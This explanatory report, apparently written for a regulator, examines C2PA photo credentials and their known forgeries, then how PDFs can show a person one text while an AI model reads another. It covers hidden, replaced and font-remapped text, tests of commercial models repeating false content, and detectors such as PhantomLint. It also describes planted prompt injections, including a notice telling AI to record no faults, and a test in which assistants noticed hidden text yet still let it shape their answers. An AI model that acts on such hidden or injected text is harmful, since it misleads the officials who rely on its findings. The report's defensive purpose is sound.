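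C2PA uses key certificates to connect the secret key to a known product. In each certificate, a certification authority vouches for the holder of a key. C2PA (2025) compares the system to the lists of authorities that web browsers rely on. The coalition publishes a trust list, and checking software traces the photograph's key certificate back to an authority on it. A forger can sign with a home-made key, but the software won't be able to trace that key to a listed authority.

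Key certificates expire, so the signature needs a timestamp to show that the phone signed while its certificate was still valid. The timestamp normally comes from an outside authority of the kind the regulator used for its root. Google (2025) describes an alternative for Pixel phones that works when there is no signal. A secure area of the phone keeps a clock that the owner can't set, and the clock stays reliable offline as long as the phone remains on.

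C2PA intends timestamped credentials to stay checkable indefinitely, but some have failed within a year, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Since an appeal may be ten years away, the regulator should check every credential on arrival and keep the dated result with the intake record.

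C2PA also runs a conformance programme for cameras, software and certification authorities. It has two assurance levels so far, and the higher one involves stronger, hardware-backed protection of the signing key. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the key's certificate includes the level, so a checker can look it up for each photograph. The level describes how well the maker protected the signing process, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "assurance" suggests. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a record of a meeting about the programme, notes that makers in the first phase only had to declare that they met the requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on such declarations and did not involve examining the product's source code.

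### What the checking software reports

The software verifies the signature and the key certificate, recomputes the file's hash and checks each assertion. It then gives one of three results, according to Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation for a widely used open-source library. "Invalid" means that the credentials fail a check or that the software can't read them. "Valid" means that the structure and the cryptography are in order. "Trusted" means that the credentials are valid and the key certificate leads to an authority on the trust list. The regulator should insist on "trusted", since a credential signed with a home-made key can still be "valid".

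None of these results concerns the truth of the assertions. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a signature certifies that a certain key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since. An honest signature on a misleading caption passes every check. C2PA has always said this, though Golaszewski and colleagues object that some of its supporters have promised more in public.

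If the company crops the valve photograph before delivering it, using an editing program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest for the cropped version and keeps the phone's manifest inside it as an "ingredient". A picture assembled from several others has several ingredients, each of which may have ingredients of its own, so the history forms a tree.

The regulator can check only the newest manifest against the file it has. The phone's hash matches the uncropped photograph, which the company hasn't delivered. The editing program is supposed to check the original when adding it and record the result, so the regulator is relying on that program. Edits can also go unrecorded. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials and then opens it in one that does, whoever signs the new manifest implicitly vouches for the crop, according to the C2PA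 explainer. The same would apply if the person had used the first program to paint over a crack. Whenever a credential lists an ingredient, the regulator should ask for the original file.

Documents can have credentials too. A PDF can hold an embedded manifest, and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, extended this to plain text documents. For formats that can't hold a manifest, C2PA allows the signer to keep it in a separate file or an online store. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests a single credential for a whole collection, with every file as an ingredient. The company could make one for its delivery, although the signed root already serves much the same purpose. For the 1,000 PDFs, credentials would help establish who made each file and with what program, but they would not reveal hidden white text.

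### Who uses it

Google has gone furthest among phone makers in adopting signed credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the Pixel 10's camera app would attach a credential to every photograph and that the app had reached the higher assurance level. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Android users of Google Messages could now look up the credentials of pictures they receive. The standard also covers images that did not come from a camera. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes how Anthropic attaches signed C2PA data to files that Claude generates, to comply with the EU's AI Act.

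Elsewhere support is patchy. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that among dedicated cameras it is concentrated in expensive models, and that as of April 2026, people viewing a picture on Instagram or X got no verifiable credential, even if the camera had signed it. The regulator will probably find credentials on only a few of the 200 photographs. A picture from a 2019 inspection almost certainly has none, and a newer one may have lost its credential if an inspector sent it through a social platform.

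### A phone that signs anything

In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a credential identifying it as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He chose the Pixel because it had the highest assurance level. Buchanan (2026) explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that the weakness lies in how a phone proves that nobody has tampered with it.

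Before Google issues a key certificate for the camera app, the phone sends an attestation showing whether its bootloader (the software that starts the operating system) is locked, whether the operating system is the manufacturer's own, and whether the latest security update is running. Taking control of a phone in the usual way requires unlocking the bootloader, and Google then refuses the certificate. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running system can gain the same control without changing any of the three, so the attestation looks normal and Google issues the certificate.

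The secret key stays in a separate secure chip, and Buchanan didn't need to extract it. The chip signs whatever data the phone's software passes to it and cannot check whether the data came from the camera. Someone who controls the software can therefore pass the chip any image and get back a genuine signature.

Updates can close software flaws, but when Buchanan published, anyone could download a working exploit for fully updated Pixels. He had first used a cheap attack on the phone's hardware. Updates mostly can't fix hardware weaknesses, although one update did stop his method on a Samsung phone. He had reported the problems at least 90 days before publishing. Google's visible response concerned a video he had uploaded to YouTube, which the site had labelled "captured with a camera". The label disappeared on the day he published. Buchanan assumed that Google had removed it by hand and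 posted another video.

A Nikon camera had failed in a similar way the year before. Golaszewski and colleagues report that Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and that Nikon revoked the camera's key certificate in November 2025. The team later ran the image through two checking tools that C2PA counts as conforming. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked.

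The specification makes the revocation check optional to protect privacy. Software that does the check must ask the authority about one key certificate at a time, which reveals what the person is checking. The specification forbids using a downloadable list of all revoked key certificates, even though a list would reveal less. The regulator has to look up revocations itself, because software can return a "trusted" result without checking for them.

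On 9 September, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, which signs photos closer to the lens and doesn't use C2PA. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) describes it as an opt-in feature of that phone's main camera. Sam Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains the process in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). He works for WITNESS, a human rights group that has long helped people use video as evidence.

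Each camera sensor generates its own secret key at the factory and never releases it. When the owner turns on Reference mode, the camera restarts in a strict state. The sensor then signs the raw pixel data, together with the earliest possible time of capture, before the data leave the sensor. A second chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and a later timestamp sets the latest possible time of capture. The owner can then send this "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The reference image still contains anything the owner removes from the ordinary photograph.

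With this design, an attacker who controls only the phone's software should not be able to get invented pixels signed. Apple can also revoke a sensor whose pictures no longer have the physical traits that its sensors produce. If the company has such photographs, the regulator should ask for the negatives early, because the phone deletes each one 30 days after developing it unless the owner intervenes.

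### A signature on nothing

Buchanan's second demonstration, in October, involved a photograph of a EuroMillions ticket. It shows the winning numbers of 28 August 2026 and has a valid timestamp from a few hours before the draw. The timestamping authority had done its job correctly. Buchanan (2026), in *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, had set the exclusion range to start at the first byte of the file and run for 3,995,383 bytes, which is the length of the whole file. The hash therefore covered nothing:

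stored hash = SHA-256(bytes outside the exclusion range) = SHA-256(empty string)

In one case, a camera's signature on a photograph covered the hash of an empty string, and the timestamp covered the signature. Someone edited the numbers in the photograph after the draw, and every check still passed because the hash of an empty string never changes. None of the verification tools they could find flagged anything. A company could use the same method to get a March timestamp for an inspection photograph and then alter the image in June.

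Software could easily reject a file that excludes everything from the hash, but a forger could exclude less. In some formats, changing a small excluded part can completely alter the picture on screen. Banning exclusions would break the standard for formats such as PNG. A PNG file consists of blocks, each ending with a checksum, a number that software computes from the block's contents to catch accidental errors. Embedding the signature in a block changes that block's checksum, so the hash has to exclude the checksum. Otherwise the hash would be wrong once the signature was embedded, and correcting it would require a new signature, which would change the checksum again.

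C2PA also cannot easily switch to listing the bytes that the hash does cover. According to its guidance for version 1.3, quoted in a GitHub discussion, the coalition chose exclusion lists because people had found several attacks on inclusion lists.

Privacy is another reason for exclusions. If the signature doesn't cover a photograph's location, the photographer can remove it later without breaking the signature. Since version 2.2, the specification has let signers exclude ordinary metadata. But excluded data can also be falsified. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which puts the location in an excluded range, and a conforming checker displayed the false location without a warning. An inspector's picture of a valve in one plant could therefore pass as a picture from another. The researchers suggest using additional signatures, instead of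 exclusions, to allow metadata to be removed.

Buchanan proposes that the specification state, for each file format, which parts a signer may exclude, and that checking software enforce this. C2PA doesn't appear to have replied in public. Neal Krawetz, who co-wrote the security analysis, had warned about large exclusion ranges in June 2025. Meanwhile, the regulator can apply a similar rule on its own. Its software can print the exclusion ranges of every credential, and staff can treat a photograph as unsigned if the excluded bytes include any part of the picture. If the location or date is in an excluded range, they should look for it elsewhere.

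Dates also need care because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues could replace one timestamp with another without any checker noticing. Their analysis led to some changes in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the standard, but they say version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on the standard for legal evidence for now.

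### What each result means for the regulator

A trusted, unrevoked credential with sensible exclusions makes the company's account of the valve photograph more likely. Either a phone of the stated model took the picture, or someone compromised one. The regulator should ask who had a reason to do that. A contractor with nothing at stake probably didn't, but a company facing a large fine could afford a spare phone and a specialist to compromise it.

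A missing credential is weak evidence of anything. The C2PA explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without one is "maybe", and it adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has a credential. The regulator's own review system may have removed the credential when converting the file, in which case the stored original will still have it. Credentials are also easy to remove deliberately. A tester for Android Authority deleted the credential from a Pixel 10 photograph and left the date, time and camera model untouched. The Pixel 10's camera app signs every picture, so if the remaining metadata list a Pixel 10 as the camera but the credential is missing, the regulator can ask the company why.

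C2PA's "durable" credentials add an invisible watermark or a searchable fingerprint of the image, so that software can find a stored copy of the manifest if the original credentials are lost. Support is still partial, and the method helps only if the signer stored a copy.

A credential that fails validation needs explaining, but the cause may not be tampering. A hash mismatch may come from routine conversion, as with the intake hashes. Validation can also fail even if the picture is unchanged, because the key certificate has expired or the checking software doesn't support the version of the standard that the camera used. The regulator should run a second tool, record both results with the version numbers, and ask the company for the original file from the phone. If the original passes, staff can compare the two pictures. If the company can't produce it, the photograph is no better as evidence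 than one without a credential.

A picture can be misleading even if its credential is perfect. An employee could display a generated image of a sound valve on a monitor and photograph it, and the phone would sign the result as a real photograph with a real capture time. Google calls this "air-gapping" on a YouTube help page quoted on Hacker News, and expects camera makers to keep developing ways of detecting it. Apple runs a private AI check on the sensor data, but Gregory notes that its technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for screens. Other evidence-gathering apps have done so for some time. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection within weeks of the launch.

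An employee could also tape a notice beside the valve, instructing any AI system to record no faults, and photograph the two together. The photograph would contain a prompt injection, even though it would not be forged and its credential would be accurate.

### The objection from privacy

A record of where a picture came from can expose the person who took it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, from July 2026, examines seven scenarios reviewed by about thirty experts. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one in which a documentary maker films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group. The clip includes her name because a setting she has never seen makes her editing software attach her account name to every file she exports.

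A worker might photograph the cracked valve and secretly send the picture to the regulator. If the regulator later has to show the file to the company, the credential might identify the worker. C2PA lets an editor redact an assertion and records that a redaction took place, so the regulator could disclose a redacted copy and restrict access to the original. Redacting a name may not be enough, though. WITNESS warns that an observer can identify someone by comparing locations, times and device details across many pictures.

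Some designs leave identity out of the signature. Google says nobody can use the key certificates to link a Pixel's pictures to each other or to their owner. Apple puts the same signature on every reference image. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) considers a photographer who wants to show that they work for a news agency without revealing, even to the agency, which of its photographers they are. A regulator could similarly accept anonymous pictures from a company's staff, but it would have nobody to question about them.

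WITNESS points out that some tools for checking credentials contact an outside server, which may log who checked which picture, when and from where. An investigator who doesn't want the company or anyone else to learn which photographs are under suspicion should run the software on the regulator's own machines. The revocation check is still a problem, because the permitted method requires contacting the certificate authority.

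### Why people use it anyway

Gregory sees defending real pictures as the main purpose of signed credentials. He and his colleagues began building tools for capturing trustworthy images and video about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake. They argued that every camera should have a mode for proving what it recorded. In the case of the worker's photograph of the cracked valve, the company's easiest defence would be to call it AI-generated. A trusted credential would make that claim harder to sustain, because the company would have to argue that the worker had compromised a phone.

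Others defend the standard because it makes forgery take more effort. In the Hacker News discussion of Buchanan's August article, supporters argued that many people don't even remove visible watermarks from AI pictures, and that locks are useful even though burglars can pick them. Someone replied that forgers wouldn't need to compromise their own phones, because a website could sign pictures for them on someone else's. Another objected that a check that is nearly always right will teach people to believe it even when it is wrong. Both replies seem right about public badges on social media. A regulator is better placed because it can examine the details of 200 credentials instead of relying on a badge.

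A credential can also establish who is accountable. A commenter at an advertising agency described using credentials to recover money from suppliers who deliver AI-generated work after promising not to. The regulator could ask the company to sign each photograph on delivery with a key in its own name. The signature wouldn't prove the photographs are genuine, but the company could no longer blame an unknown contractor for a forged one. It would also have a reason to check them before signing.

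## Checking that the model reads what a person sees

Hashes and credentials cover the bytes of a file, but people and models read what software produces from those bytes. When an official opens inspection report 417, a PDF viewer draws the page on the screen, while the regulator's AI system receives text that a conversion program extracted from the same file. If the page and the extracted text differ, the official and the model are reading different content, even though the file and its hash are the same.

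### Two views of one page

A PDF stores each page as a list of drawing commands. A text command places a string of character codes at a position on the page and names a font, which holds the shape to draw for each code. A viewer follows the commands to draw the rendered view, which is the page as a person sees it.

Software that extracts text ignores the shapes and works out which letter each code stands for. Many fonts include a table that gives the letter for every code. If a font has no table, the software tries the names of the shapes, and if that fails, it may treat the code itself as the letter. The author of a PDF can also attach alternative text to a passage, which some extraction programs return in place of the words on the page. The text that the software returns is the extracted view.

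The PDF format doesn't require the text a model reads to match what a person sees. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, don't regard this as a defect. The separate route for text lets people search a PDF, copy from it or use a screen reader, and the standard dates from before anyone fed extracted text to language models.

To find where the views can diverge, the two Tulane University researchers had a language model search a machine-readable version of the standard for possible weak points. They treated its suggestions only as hypotheses, then generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. Liu and Ming merged the many differences that shared a cause and dropped the unstable cases, which left 25 distinct mismatches.

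### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and Ming sort the 25 into four families:

- Replaced text (3 mismatches): the page shows one thing and the file declares that the text is something else. An inspection report could display "cracked" while extraction returns "sound".
- Hidden text (11): extraction returns words that the viewer doesn't visibly show, because they are white on white, for example, or transparent, or beyond the edge of the page. Elliott's court filing used this kind.
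- Changed reading order (3): every word is visible, but the software takes the words in a different order from a person. In a table of valves and verdicts, a model might attach one valve's verdict to another.
- Wrongly decoded fonts (8): a font lacks some of the information about its letters, so each extraction program has to guess. The page looks normal and the extracted text contains wrong or scrambled characters.

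Fourteen of the 25 mismatches involve no hidden text. If a report shows the word "cracked" but the model reads "sound", a filter that deletes white, tiny or transparent text would find nothing to delete.

Filters also miss much of the text that really is hidden. OpenDataLoader, a PDF converter that advertises protection against prompt injection, removed the text in only 3 of the 11 hidden-text mismatches. The service that runs the Kimi K2.6 model mostly dropped standalone hidden paragraphs, but usually let through a few hidden characters on the same line as a visible answer, which would be enough to change a valve number.

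*Noroboto*, a report by the legal software maker Tritium, describes a test in which the text extracted from a contract was altered. A person reading the contract saw that Maryland law governed it, while the extracted text said Delaware. Every AI platform tested reported Delaware when given the contract as a Word file, and most did so for the PDF. When the testers scrambled a whole document, the strongest models detected the problem, made an image of the pages and read that instead. They did not detect the alteration when most of the text was legible. Tritium suspects that AI agents accept readable text without checking the image because the check takes more computation. A change to one important word may therefore be harder for a model to detect than a change to the whole document.

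### What it means for the views to match

Requiring the two views to be identical would fail many honest files, because extraction often moves a page number or splits a word. Liu and Ming instead compare what the two views claim. For a document D, let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see, and let Xₑ(D) be the set of claims in the text that extraction program e produces. They define two properties:

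Soundness: no material claim in Xₑ(D) is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.

Completeness: Xₑ(D) omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if its presence, absence or contradiction would change the result. For the regulator, the condition of a valve is material, but a garbled page footer isn't. Hidden text that describes an invented repair violates soundness. Extraction violates completeness if it drops the only sentence that mentions a crack. Completeness here concerns the contents of one file, whereas the certificate's completeness claim concerns whether the model received every file.

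The subscript e matters because the same PDF can be sound with one extraction program and unsound with another. A certificate of consistency therefore has to include the name and version of the program that produced the extracted view.

### How many mismatches reach a model

Liu and Ming first tested the 25 mismatches on 16 PDF tools, using a one-page file with a harmless marker for each mismatch. Each mismatch caused at least one tool to fail, and no tool handled all 25 correctly. Among the ten tools that both display pages and extract text, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest failures, with 9. PDFium, the PDF engine in Google Chrome, had 22. Acrobat's score slightly overstates its performance because it produced no usable text from several of the font files, which Liu and Ming count as a loss of availability and not as a false reading.

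They then built realistic one-page documents containing the same mismatches and sent them to seven commercial AI services with ordinary requests, such as summarising a news article or answering a question from the document. The March 2026 tests covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4.2 and the Chinese models GLM-5.1, Qwen-Long and Kimi K2.6. The altered text contained false claims and wrong answers but no instructions, so a defence that looks for commands would have found nothing.

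All seven services repeated the false material for some of the 25 mismatches, ranging from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming counted a mismatch as successful if it worked in at least one of ten attempts, which could have inflated the totals. But most of the successes were consistent. In the summary tests, 65 of the 69 successful combinations of mismatch and service worked at least eight times out of ten, as did 96 of the 100 in the question tests.

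In 1,260 control runs on the same documents without the mismatches, no model produced the false claim or answer, which indicates that the models would not have made the errors anyway.

### The conversion matters more than the model

The same model can be more or less vulnerable depending on how the PDF reaches it. The table shows how many of the 25 mismatches succeeded when Liu and Ming sent the PDFs through the provider's API (the interface other programs use to send requests), another company's cloud, or the provider's chat website.

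| Model | Provider's API | Another cloud | Chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | – | 0 for one page, 21 for 120 pages |

More capable models from the same company didn't necessarily do better. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, but the same 15 mismatches worked on all three, presumably because they share one conversion service. On GPT-5.5, 18 worked, three fewer than on GPT-5.4. The three that stopped working all hid text through its size or position, while the ones that replaced text still worked. Running a model on the regulator's own computer doesn't prevent the problem either. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing this, passed on the altered text for 16 and 17 mismatches respectively.

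On Gemini's chat website, none of the 25 mismatches worked in one-page documents, which suggests that the site was reading images of the pages. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the altered one. Still none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120. The site appears to switch to text extraction for long documents, perhaps to save money, and it doesn't notify users. A regulator that had tested the site only on a short inspection report would therefore have been wrong to trust it with a long maintenance manual.

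According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app has a similar limit. It analyses the text and visual elements of PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of longer ones. The regulator should find out whether its own system has such a limit and record the page count of every file.

Below the threshold, a model often receives both an image of each page and the extracted text. Anthropic's *PDF support* says that the company's API sends both, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Google's API has also given the model a PDF's embedded text since Gemini 3. A model that receives both could in principle compare them, but many false claims still got through these APIs in Liu and Ming's tests, so having the image is not much of a safeguard.

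The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's documentation already uses Opus 5.5 in its examples, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of models that new. A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that hidden text still gets through.

### The quiz with an invisible sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. Each had five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation that no reader could see, and several odd requests to AI systems, such as a request to identify themselves. It also listed two of the visible questions in reverse order.

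Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet without mentioning any hidden text. With the ordinary quiz, both solved only the visible problems. With the altered quiz, both also solved the hidden sixth problem. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that this problem wasn't on the printed page and that it was included for completeness. Codex wrote that it had treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but still included the sixth answer. Neither assistant complied with the odd requests or followed the reversed order.

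Each assistant was given each version only once, so the test gives no failure rate, and Howard couldn't see how either product converted the PDF. But the test shows that a model can notice a mismatch, report it and still let it change the work. If hidden text in report 417 described a repair, the model might mention in passing that the passage wasn't visible and then take the valve off its list of defects. The regulator can reduce this risk by asking the model to list any text that appears in only one view, and by searching all its answers for such remarks. But ChatGPT mentioned Elliott's hidden text only after reporters asked about it, so the lack of a remark is weak evidence that a file has no hidden text, and the regulator also needs checks that don't depend on the model.

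### Scanning the file's structure

The fastest check is to scan the PDF for features that could make what the model reads differ from what a person sees, such as alternative text, commands that paint nothing, switched-off layers and fonts with missing information. Liu and Ming's scanner for these features took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average. At that speed, the regulator's 1,000 PDFs would take about five minutes.

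The scanner flagged all 25 of its developers' own test files, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they had written each rule with one of those files in mind. It caught five of seven samples from someone else's collection of PDF injections and missed two that used methods not covered by the 25 test files. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around a known defence, could study the published scanner and look for another way to make the model read something different from what a person sees.

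Tritium proposes a separate test for fonts that mislabel their characters. Software draws every letter and digit in an embedded font, reads the drawings with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images to text, and checks that each result matches the character the font declares. This detects a shape that looks like an M but is declared to be a D, without anyone having to read the contract. The prototype covers only unaccented letters and digits, and it examines only the font, so it would miss alternative text attached to a passage.

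### Reading the image instead

The regulator could also discard the text extracted from the file. Its software would turn every page into an image and give the model either that image or the text OCR reads from it. Words that exist only in the file's text layer would then never reach the model.

Good evidence supports this approach. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested six platforms using fonts with remapped letters and found that most of those relying on text extraction were vulnerable, while those using OCR were not. They recommend rendering documents and reading them with computer vision wherever security matters. Gemini's zero score on short documents is further evidence for this.

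Reading the page image can also be more accurate when nobody has tampered with the file. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose text layer contained accidental errors. The testers first suspected the export software, but they found the same errors when they copied text directly from the PDF. They concluded that OCR or another way of reading the image can be more faithful than a PDF's own text.

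The main drawback is time. In Liu and Ming's comparison, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF. At that rate, the regulator's delivery would take over five and a half hours, which one computer could do overnight. That much processing per file could be a serious expense for a service with millions of users, and it may explain why some services switch to text for long files.

Rendering also doesn't guarantee that the model sees exactly what a person sees. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that OCR software can read text so close to white that no official would notice it. He blurs low-contrast areas of the page before running OCR, and the regulator could do the same. Some fonts exploit the difference between human and machine vision. *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't*, from Tom's Guide, covers one, and Dobrozenský reports in *Vytvořil písmo, které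 oklame umělou inteligenci* on another that shows people one message and leads AI to read a different one.

### Comparing both views

A third check extracts the text, reads the rendered page with OCR and compares the two. It doesn't depend on how someone made them differ, so it can catch methods that no scanner has rules for.

Two honest conversions of one document never match exactly. The DAISY Consortium notes that page markers, formatting and paragraph breaks all differ, so a character-by-character comparison would turn up too many harmless discrepancies. Its testers instead lined up corresponding paragraphs and kept only those of at least 100 characters. That is a reasonable way to measure transcription quality, but a tampering check couldn't use it, because it would skip short lines such as "Valve 12: sound", which has 15 characters.

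PhantomLint, the tool Murray built at the University of Melbourne, limits the comparison in another way. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text of the document in blocks, after making switched-off layers and text beyond the page edge available to the extraction software.
2. It looks for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review.
3. If a block contains one, it makes an image of the part of the page where the block should appear and reads that image with OCR.
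4. It reports any suspicious words that are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

The third step distinguishes a hidden instruction from a visible one, which may be harmless. Murray's paper contains many visible examples of prompt injection, so a detector that examined only the text would flag the paper.

PhantomLint raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers (about 0.09%) accepted by ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, all because of OCR errors. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in some of them. PhantomLint found none, so either the authors had removed them before publication or the tool missed them. It found the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints. But Murray had collected many of these documents by searching for phrases like the ones on the tool's list, so their prompts were relatively easy to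 catch.

The second step is a serious limitation for the regulator. If a contractor's report shows "cracked" on the page but the extracted text contains "sound", nothing resembles an instruction, so PhantomLint never compares the two. PhantomLint is also slow. It takes 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so 1,000 PDFs would take about 19 hours.

The regulator could instead apply Liu and Ming's idea of a material claim and compare findings. It would run the analysis twice, once from the extracted text alone and once from the page images alone, and have officials examine every defect that only one run finds. Harmless differences in spacing would mostly not affect the findings, while a changed verdict on a valve should. Because answers vary between runs even with identical inputs, a discrepancy would justify checking the page but would not prove tampering.

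| Check | Time for 1,000 PDFs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural scan | About 5 minutes | Fast enough for every file | Covers only known constructions |
| Reading images only | Over 5.5 hours | Keeps the text layer away from the model | OCR errors and text too faint for people |
| PhantomLint | About 19 hours | Few false alarms | Ignores altered facts |
| Full comparison of both views | Over 5.5 hours, plus review | Can catch unknown constructions | Many harmless differences |

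The times come from tests that processed academic papers on different computers, so short invoices should take less time. The work is also easy to split among several machines.

### What a reviewer does with an alarm

A structural scan reports that the two views could differ, which is often true of harmless files. Liu and Ming ran their scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers and got these rates:

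| Feature found | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Incomplete font information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The font rule flagged about 320 of the academic papers. The typesetting software that many scientists use often embeds fonts without the table of letters, so the pages look right but extraction programs have to infer the letters. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 of these papers and found nothing suspicious. They advise comparing the two views after such an alarm rather than rejecting the file.

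The regulator can expect at most 27 flagged files out of 1,000 if the company's PDFs resemble those on the web, and up to about 100 if they resemble academic papers. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each could finish 100 in just over a working day. The conference committee that accepted Liu and Ming's paper was concerned that the scanner's rigid rules can't be adjusted to trade missed attacks against false alarms, which could make the scanner unsuitable for some uses. This is a bigger problem for a service that must accept or refuse each upload immediately than for a regulator whose staff can check the flagged files.

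The reviewer should start with replaced and hidden text, which are rare in ordinary files. They open the flagged page in a viewer and compare it with the extracted text to see whether any difference could change a finding. If the two match, they record the alarm as harmless. If a formula or footer is garbled, they note that and give the model the page image. If a difference could change a finding, they remove the extracted text from the analysis and ask the company who produced the document. The certificate should state how many files the scanner flagged and what the reviewers concluded, since "no problems found" could also mean that nobody looked.

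Some of the company's older inspection reports are probably scans in which all the extracted text is invisible, and these need separate treatment. The software firm OneOffTech explains that OCR programs put a layer of transparent text over a scanned page to make it searchable, and that watermarks may also use transparent text. If the regulator's rules flag invisible text, they will flag every such report. If they exempt scans, somebody could alter the invisible layer without being detected. The safest course is to discard the layer and run OCR on the scan again.

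### Detectors that learn from examples

Developers can train a detector on clean and tampered PDFs instead of writing rules by hand. A high score can be misleading, because the detector may have learned to recognise traces of how the researchers made the tampered files. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to expose this problem.

The dataset contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents such as invoices, memos and forms. About a third contain a hidden instruction. Each of these has a harmless counterpart made from the same base document, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the layout or subject. All versions of a document are placed together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could do well on the test by remembering documents from training.

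The main detector uses both the structure of the PDF and its extracted text, from which the researchers had removed known giveaways. On the test files it caught 971 of 973 injected PDFs and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. It also gave the injected file a higher score than its counterpart in all 973 pairs. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter of the injected files. Detectors that used only the structure also performed poorly.

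One simple detector that counted words in the extracted text got a perfect score. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied partly on marker words their own program had put around each hidden instruction. They discounted the result because a real attacker wouldn't include those markers. If a certificate says a detector scored 100%, readers should ask who made the test files and how.

The 78 false alarms amount to a rate of 4%. If one of the company's 1,000 PDFs contained a hidden instruction, the detector would flag about 41 files at that rate, 40 of them wrongly. There could be fewer false alarms in practice, because the published scores imply that almost all of them came from the matched counterparts rather than the clean originals.

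The detector also did worse on hiding methods that the researchers had left out of its training. It still handled several well, but when instructions were spread through a text as an acrostic, it ranked the injected file above its counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that their results don't establish robustness to real-world PDFs, scanned documents, unfamiliar hiding methods or adaptive attackers. The regulator therefore can't put the detector's 99.8% catch rate in a certificate about the company's files. It would first have to test the detector on similar documents, including some in which its own staff had hidden text.

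### Controlling the conversion

If the regulator uploads PDFs and lets its AI provider convert them, it can't fully check either view. The regulator can't see the text that the provider's software extracts, so its log contains the file it sent but not the text the model received. The conversion may also change when the provider releases a new version, as OpenAI's apparently did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

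It is better for the regulator to convert the files itself. Its software can turn every page of the 1,000 PDFs into an image and send the model either the images or text read from them with OCR. The provider then has no hidden text layer to extract, so it can't silently switch to one when a manual is long. The log covers exactly what the model was given, and staff who dispute a reading can compare it with the original page.

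A regulator that can't avoid the provider's conversion can at least test it. Liu and Ming published their test files, and four pages were enough to tell apart all 16 PDF tools they tested. Staff could upload those pages, ask the model to transcribe them and see which mismatches appear. They should repeat the test with long documents and after every change of model. The test shows how the conversion behaves, but it doesn't reliably identify the program behind it, because providers may add their own filters or clean up the text.

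An input can contain an attack even when a person and the model see exactly the same thing. The instruction printed in ordinary black type on page 40 of the maintenance manual, for example, looks the same to both, so comparing the two views would not detect it.

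## Screening text for injected instructions

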